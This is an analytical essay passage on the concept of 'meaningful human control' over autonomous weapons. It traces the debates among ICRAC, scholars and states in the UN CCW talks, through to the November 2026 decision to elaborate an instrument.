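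### The standard set by existing weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, object that ICRAC's conditions describe control that has rarely existed in war. Soldiers have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and no one can stop a rock once it is thrown. A fighter pilot who fires beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have seconds to decide. At least 30 countries have supervised defensive systems that fire without a person pressing a button for each target. Horowitz and Scharre think states are unlikely to adopt a definition that outlaws weapons they already use without controversy, and that such a definition misses what is new about autonomy.

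Their own definition has three requirements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. The weapon must be properly designed and tested, and the operators properly trained, so that they can control it effectively. No one person has to know everything. A pilot who bombs a planned target may rely on the people who chose it, who are responsible for that choice.

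The objection succeeds against the demand for "full" awareness, which no commander ever has, but it is weaker against the purpose behind ICRAC's conditions. A person who throws a rock can see the target, and the rock lands almost at once, so very little can change in between. Awareness and the ability to abort matter more as the delay between decision and impact grows. A treaty could scale both requirements to that delay, so that they would restrict a weapon that searches for hours but not rocks or artillery shells.

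Existing practice is also sometimes less settled than the objection assumes. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile worked only in an autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently sought a modification to let a person select the target with a laser.

Defensive systems can also cause harm. Horowitz and Scharre mention that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Patriot air defense system mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the pilots. Campaigners tend to tolerate missile defenses because these systems do not target people, but that reasoning assumes the system can tell a missile from an aircraft.

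Horowitz and Scharre's standard is demanding. They say that someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not have meaningful control over the weapon it fires. The officers with 600 targets are not quite in that position, but 72 seconds brings them close. The Bakhmut crew made a conscious decision and apparently understood their weapon very well. It is doubtful that they knew enough to ensure a lawful attack, because they had no way of learning whether a soldier in the area had been wounded or had given up.

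### Definitions that do not count decisions

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who had written a paper on human control for ICRAC in 2019, start from three roles for the human. A "fail-safe actor" stops a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm. An "accountability attractor" ensures that someone can be held legally responsible if the weapon causes a violation of the law. A "moral agency enactor" ensures that decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property come from a moral agent.

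They argue that no single level of control fills these roles for every weapon. They adapt a scale from Noel Sharkey that runs from a human who selects and attacks the target to a machine that does both within preset limits. A human veto can be enough for a fixed defense against incoming projectiles in predictable, uncluttered surroundings. It would not be enough for every weapon, partly because of automation bias and partly because faster weapons would leave the supervisor too little time to use it.

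The drones near Bakhmut had no fail-safe actor once they were in the air. The officers in the invented example must approve each target before the attack, which is a higher level of control than a veto. In practice they would serve mainly as accountability attractors, because every strike could be traced to an officer who approved it, but none of them would have time to prevent mistakes or make a moral judgment.

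The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract test with two conditions, which *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) restates for engineers. *Tracking* requires the system, including its human users, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature and ignores humidity. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects.

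If, as their maker says, the drones killed whatever they found, they fail the tracking condition, because they would have killed even someone trying to surrender. They may come closer to meeting the tracing condition, at least on the technical side, because their maker knew exactly what they would do. A missile defense system can meet both conditions if it holds fire for airliners and its officers understand when it might mistake one for a missile.

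Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The three officers would be responsible for 600 decisions but could properly make perhaps 72 of them.

But tracking and tracing do not require a new human decision for each attack. A future weapon that reliably recognised surrender and held fire when a commander would want it to might meet both conditions while choosing its own targets, and Asaro would still forbid it. Anyone who uses this definition to spell out his norm therefore gives up its "each and every" requirement.

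Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", based on the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. The machine would act on its own within the commander's intent. They argue that direct control loses the speed that makes autonomy useful and fails when an enemy jams the communication link.

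Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a medical evacuation. A commander tells an uncrewed vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital by a partly concealed route, and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle reports it, but the message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without a reply. When contact returns, the commander approves. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as the system working well, which is probably right for an ambulance.

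The example is much less reassuring as a model for using force. If an armed machine exceeds its limits because the radio has failed, approving its action later cannot bring back the people it killed. Hepworth and colleagues want ethical and legal constraints built into the machine's choices, so they need not accept a weapon that kills everything it finds. But the order given to the drones near Bakhmut was a clear statement of intent, and they seem to have carried it out, so command in this sense is compatible with what Asaro wants to prevent.

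### ICRAC's acceptance of some automated targeting

ICRAC's statements on whether autonomous weapons can be under meaningful human control are hard to reconcile. In March 2019 Asaro told the CCW on ICRAC's behalf that states which wanted genuine meaningful human control would, "by definition", not be using autonomous weapon systems. In May 2025 he delivered a statement in which ICRAC accepted supervised automated targeting of objects that are military by nature. By the 2019 definition, such supervised weapons would either not be autonomous or not be under meaningful control.

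ICRAC may have changed its use of "autonomous" to describe what the machine does rather than what the human fails to do, or it may have worked within the Red Cross proposal to help secure a treaty. Either way, it has loosened its conditions for one class of targets. A human supervisor can still abort an attack and probably keeps some awareness of it, but supervision does not guarantee that anyone deliberates about each tank before the machine fires.

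ICRAC's 2025 statement still opposes automated targeting of people and of civilian objects, even civilian objects that military use has made lawful targets. A machine could therefore pick out a tank under supervision, but not a road bridge that the tank's army was using for supplies. Attacking the bridge requires weighing its military value against its value to the people who live there, and ICRAC holds that only a person can do that.

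None of this shows that Asaro has changed his own view. He gave both statements on behalf of the committee, and in 2012 he had already left it to treaty negotiators to decide whether to cover or exempt missile defenses and supervisory systems.

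## How the idea spread through the UN weapons talks

Asaro did not coin the phrase "meaningful human control", though he came close in his 2012 article, where he wrote that a human must be "meaningfully involved" in each decision to use lethal force. The British group Article 36 put the phrase at the centre of the debate. In April 2013 it published a paper on British policy that called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It is hard to tell whether Asaro's article influenced the wording. ICRAC and Article 36 both helped to launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that month, so they had plenty of opportunity to borrow from each other.

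The new phrase suited diplomats because a government could endorse human control without endorsing a ban, and every army already believes that it controls its weapons. Control is also a looser idea than Asaro's, because a person can control a weapon in many ways without deciding on each target.

### What states had agreed by 2019

The CCW's member states first discussed autonomous weapons at an informal meeting of experts in Geneva in May 2014. Many delegations there took up the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. More informal meetings followed, and in 2016 the members set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

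The group drew up ten possible guiding principles in 2018 and agreed on eleven in 2019. In them, states affirmed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principle added in 2019 concerns "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles come closest to human control in a reference to "a responsible chain of human command and control", which describes any ordinary military hierarchy.

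States had therefore accepted Asaro's premise that a machine cannot take over an officer's responsibility, but not his conclusion that a human must make each decision. A commander who launches a weapon and answers for whatever it does satisfies the principle on responsibility, even if nobody considered the people it kills. In August 2019, Asaro complained on ICRAC's behalf that the group's draft text omitted human control.

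### The Martens Clause and public conscience

In "Jus nascendi, Robotic Weapons and the Martens Clause", a chapter in the 2016 collection *Robot Law*, Asaro had meanwhile explained how a norm could carry legal weight without a treaty. He uses "jus nascendi" to mean law that is still forming. When only humans could decide to kill, nobody needed a rule requiring humans to make that decision. A new technology can expose such an assumption, and people then have to argue over whether it was already a norm.

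The Martens Clause stops states from treating the absence of a rule as permission. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed the original version at the Hague peace conference of 1899. The modern version says that where no treaty covers a case, people are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Asaro thinks a requirement of human control can draw on both humanity and public conscience while states are still arguing about a treaty. Lawyers disagree about how much legal force the clause has on its own. Some read it as a guide to interpreting other rules, in which case it could support a human-control norm but not create one.

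It is also unclear how to find out what public conscience dictates. In 2015 Asaro and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who with Scharre had criticised ICRAC's conditions, disagreed over whether opinion surveys could settle the matter. Campaigners had pointed to polls. The political scientist Charli Carpenter had surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013 and found 55 per cent opposed to autonomous weapons and 26 per cent in favour. In a survey published in 2015 by the Open Roboethics initiative, a research group, 67 per cent of the 1,002 respondents from 54 countries wanted an international ban on all such weapons, and 85 per cent thought that nobody should use them for offensive purposes.

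Horowitz suspected that such answers depended on asking about the weapons without context. He ran two survey experiments in which he described different circumstances to different American respondents. People were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when doing so would protect American troops. He concluded that opposition depended on the circumstances, and that nobody should claim with much confidence that the weapons offend the public conscience.

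Asaro objected that conscience has a moral meaning that opinion lacks, and that a society works out what its conscience requires through public debate, scholarship, art and collective action as well as private reflection. A quick answer to a questionnaire captures little of that. This is a fair criticism of Horowitz's experiments, since someone who accepts a weapon because a rival has one may be expressing fear rather than a moral view. But it applies just as much to the polls that favour a ban. Asaro's view of conscience also leaves him without a clear way to tell whether he is wrong, because the people who debate, write and campaign about killer robots are mostly people who already object to them.

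Governments' votes are perhaps better evidence of an emerging norm. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee on 29 October 2026. But voting for a resolution demands little of a government, and international courts give particular weight to the states most affected by a custom when deciding whether it has become law. For autonomous weapons, those states include the United States and Russia, which build them and resist binding rules.

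### What each government's wording permits

"Meaningful human control" is potentially the strictest wording, because a government that adopts it has to show that its control is more than nominal. Under ICRAC's reading, a person must be aware of the target area and able to abort the attack, so states would have to give up weapons like the drones near Bakhmut. Some governments interpret the phrase in a way that might require only a legal review before deployment.

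The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" to "meaningful human control". Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise that judgment. American officials have told the CCW that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding when, where and why to launch. The directive therefore permits weapons that select their own targets, including people, although most new types need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding.

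Those approvals bind only the US military, and the Pentagon can change them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on identifying and eliminating "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, and a review by senior officials is easy to see as one. Hiebert describes the memo in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* as part of a wider loss of American interest in restraint.

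The CCW's negotiators tried to combine the two sets of terms. In 2023 the member states asked the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. The text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Judgement" came from the American formula and "control" from the campaigners, while "context-appropriate" let the required amount of either vary. In September 2025 delegates were still debating what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

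ICRAC was willing to work with the compromise. In May 2025 the General Assembly held consultations in New York, which were open to countries outside the CCW. Asaro spoke there for ICRAC and welcomed a passage in the draft under which a human would assess legal obligations and ethical considerations, particularly the effects of a weapon's selection and engagement functions. The passage comes closer to his norm than anything in the guiding principles because it requires a human to make an ethical assessment. But it does not require a new assessment of each target, so an officer who thought carefully about a six-hour search before launching it could plausibly claim to have complied.

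In "A Meaningful Floor for 'Meaningful Human Control'" (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observes that nearly everyone supports the phrase, though nobody knows precisely what it means. She sees some value in this ambiguity because states that could never agree on a definition may still agree on a principle, and they can adapt it as the technology changes. But someone may also interpret the phrase in a way that undermines protections the law already gives. Crootof therefore wants existing humanitarian law to set a minimum standard for every interpretation. A state could argue about how much supervision a drone needs, but it could not use a supervisor's presence to excuse an attack that fails to distinguish civilians from combatants.

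Her limit would rule out the worst readings, but it would not give Asaro what he wants, because his disagreement with the Pentagon is mostly about attacks that existing law may permit. A minimum set at existing law also would not stop states from negotiating the wording down to that level, as they largely did in 2026.

### The 2026 negotiating text

By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). None of the text was secure, however. In the preamble to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood that December, delegates had recorded that nothing had reached consensus until everything had. (LAWS is the CCW's abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

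The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari examines the definition that states agreed on. The definition covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

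This is close to Asaro's definition, and it covers his example of a surveillance drone, a distant computer and a missile at a third site. Earlier drafts had required the parts to be "functionally integrated". Sari thinks the looser wording may cover a network whose parts change from one attack to the next, and perhaps also sensors that are merely able to feed information into an attack. States might then have to give those sensors the same legal review as weapons, and it is not clear that they meant to. A few weeks earlier, in its working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) had called the draft definition workable and principled, and warned states not to weaken it.

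The definition describes what a machine can do, so a system may count as autonomous even while a human supervises it. This contradicts ICRAC's argument in 2018 and 2019 that a weapon under meaningful human control is by definition not autonomous. A treaty that uses the new wording has to specify the control it requires, but states removed much of that detail.

The South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 compared the report with the chair's draft of 5 June. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) lists several safeguards that states deleted:

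- a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how a system works
- a ban on using a system when nobody can foresee and limit an attack's effects as the law requires
- a limit on the number of attacks a system may carry out by itself
- a rule that a system may not substantially change its targets or mission without a human's approval

Delegations gave several reasons for the cuts. Russia, India and Israel objected that words such as "traceable" and "explainable" were unclear, although a delegate from the University of Nottingham supplied definitions the next day. Turkey argued that nobody could demand absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Israel opposed the rule on foreseeing effects, arguing that the law of war judges commanders on whether they made a reasonable effort with the information they had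 and does not require them to foresee everything a weapon will do. The United States considered the same rule redundant because another provision already required lawful use.

Israel's description of the law is largely right for a commander who faces surprises, but it is less persuasive for a weapon that searches for hours, because the commander chose a weapon that would act on facts she could not yet know. The American objection is weaker than it seems. If the rule only restated existing law, keeping it would have placed no new obligation on the United States. Austria also pointed out that the provision had long been in the text without objection.

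The loss of the limit on the number of attacks may matter most for Asaro's idea. A cap would have helped keep a single attack from growing to cover a whole region, which Roff and Moyes wanted to prevent. Without either the cap or the rule on changing targets, a person can authorize a great deal of killing with a single decision at launch.

Delegates also disagreed over word order. The June draft called for "human judgement and control", while the United States and others wanted "control and human judgement". Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on those decisions by starting, changing or stopping an attack. The June wording requires a human to do both, while the alternative, which Portugal and Pakistan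 resisted, could let software exercise the control. Hankyoreh 21 reports that "human control" was dropped. An officer who judges that an attack has become unlawful but cannot stop it has exercised human judgement, but she would fail ICRAC's abort condition.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

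### The decision of 21 November 2026

The report went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva on 16–20 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Ireland, had proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol within a year. In late October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 instead.

A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. His newsletter belongs to Lex International, which wants a treaty, but news agencies confirm the outcome. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed every operative part of the text as disputed. During Friday night, the "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding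 elements. At about 2 a.m., the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

On Saturday 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, but states left open whether it would be legally binding. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the process should work out which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate. That resembles the Red Cross's two-tier approach, but the final mandate does not commit states to it.

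The United States largely wants each state to set its own controls in line with existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Bot Mutiny also reports that before the conference the United States joined Russia, Israel and others in opposing a timetable for a binding instrument. Russia has long told the CCW that existing law is adequate and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. At the UN in May 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations gave priority to human control but said that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", as Hiebert recounts. In Geneva, the head of Russia's delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

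Both governments present this as a legal position, but they also have a military interest in it. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the Associated Press attributed their resistance to wanting more freedom to develop such weapons. The two explanations are compatible, since a government that trusts existing law to restrain its own forces loses little by keeping that freedom, and neither government expects its rivals to show much restraint.

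Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" while conceding that people could see it less favorably. Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty must now look outside the CCW. After the CCW disappointed them, willing governments negotiated the treaties that ban land mines and cluster munitions elsewhere. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could restore the word "human" before "control" and set limits on each attack. The United States and Russia joined neither of the earlier treaties and would probably stay out of this one too.
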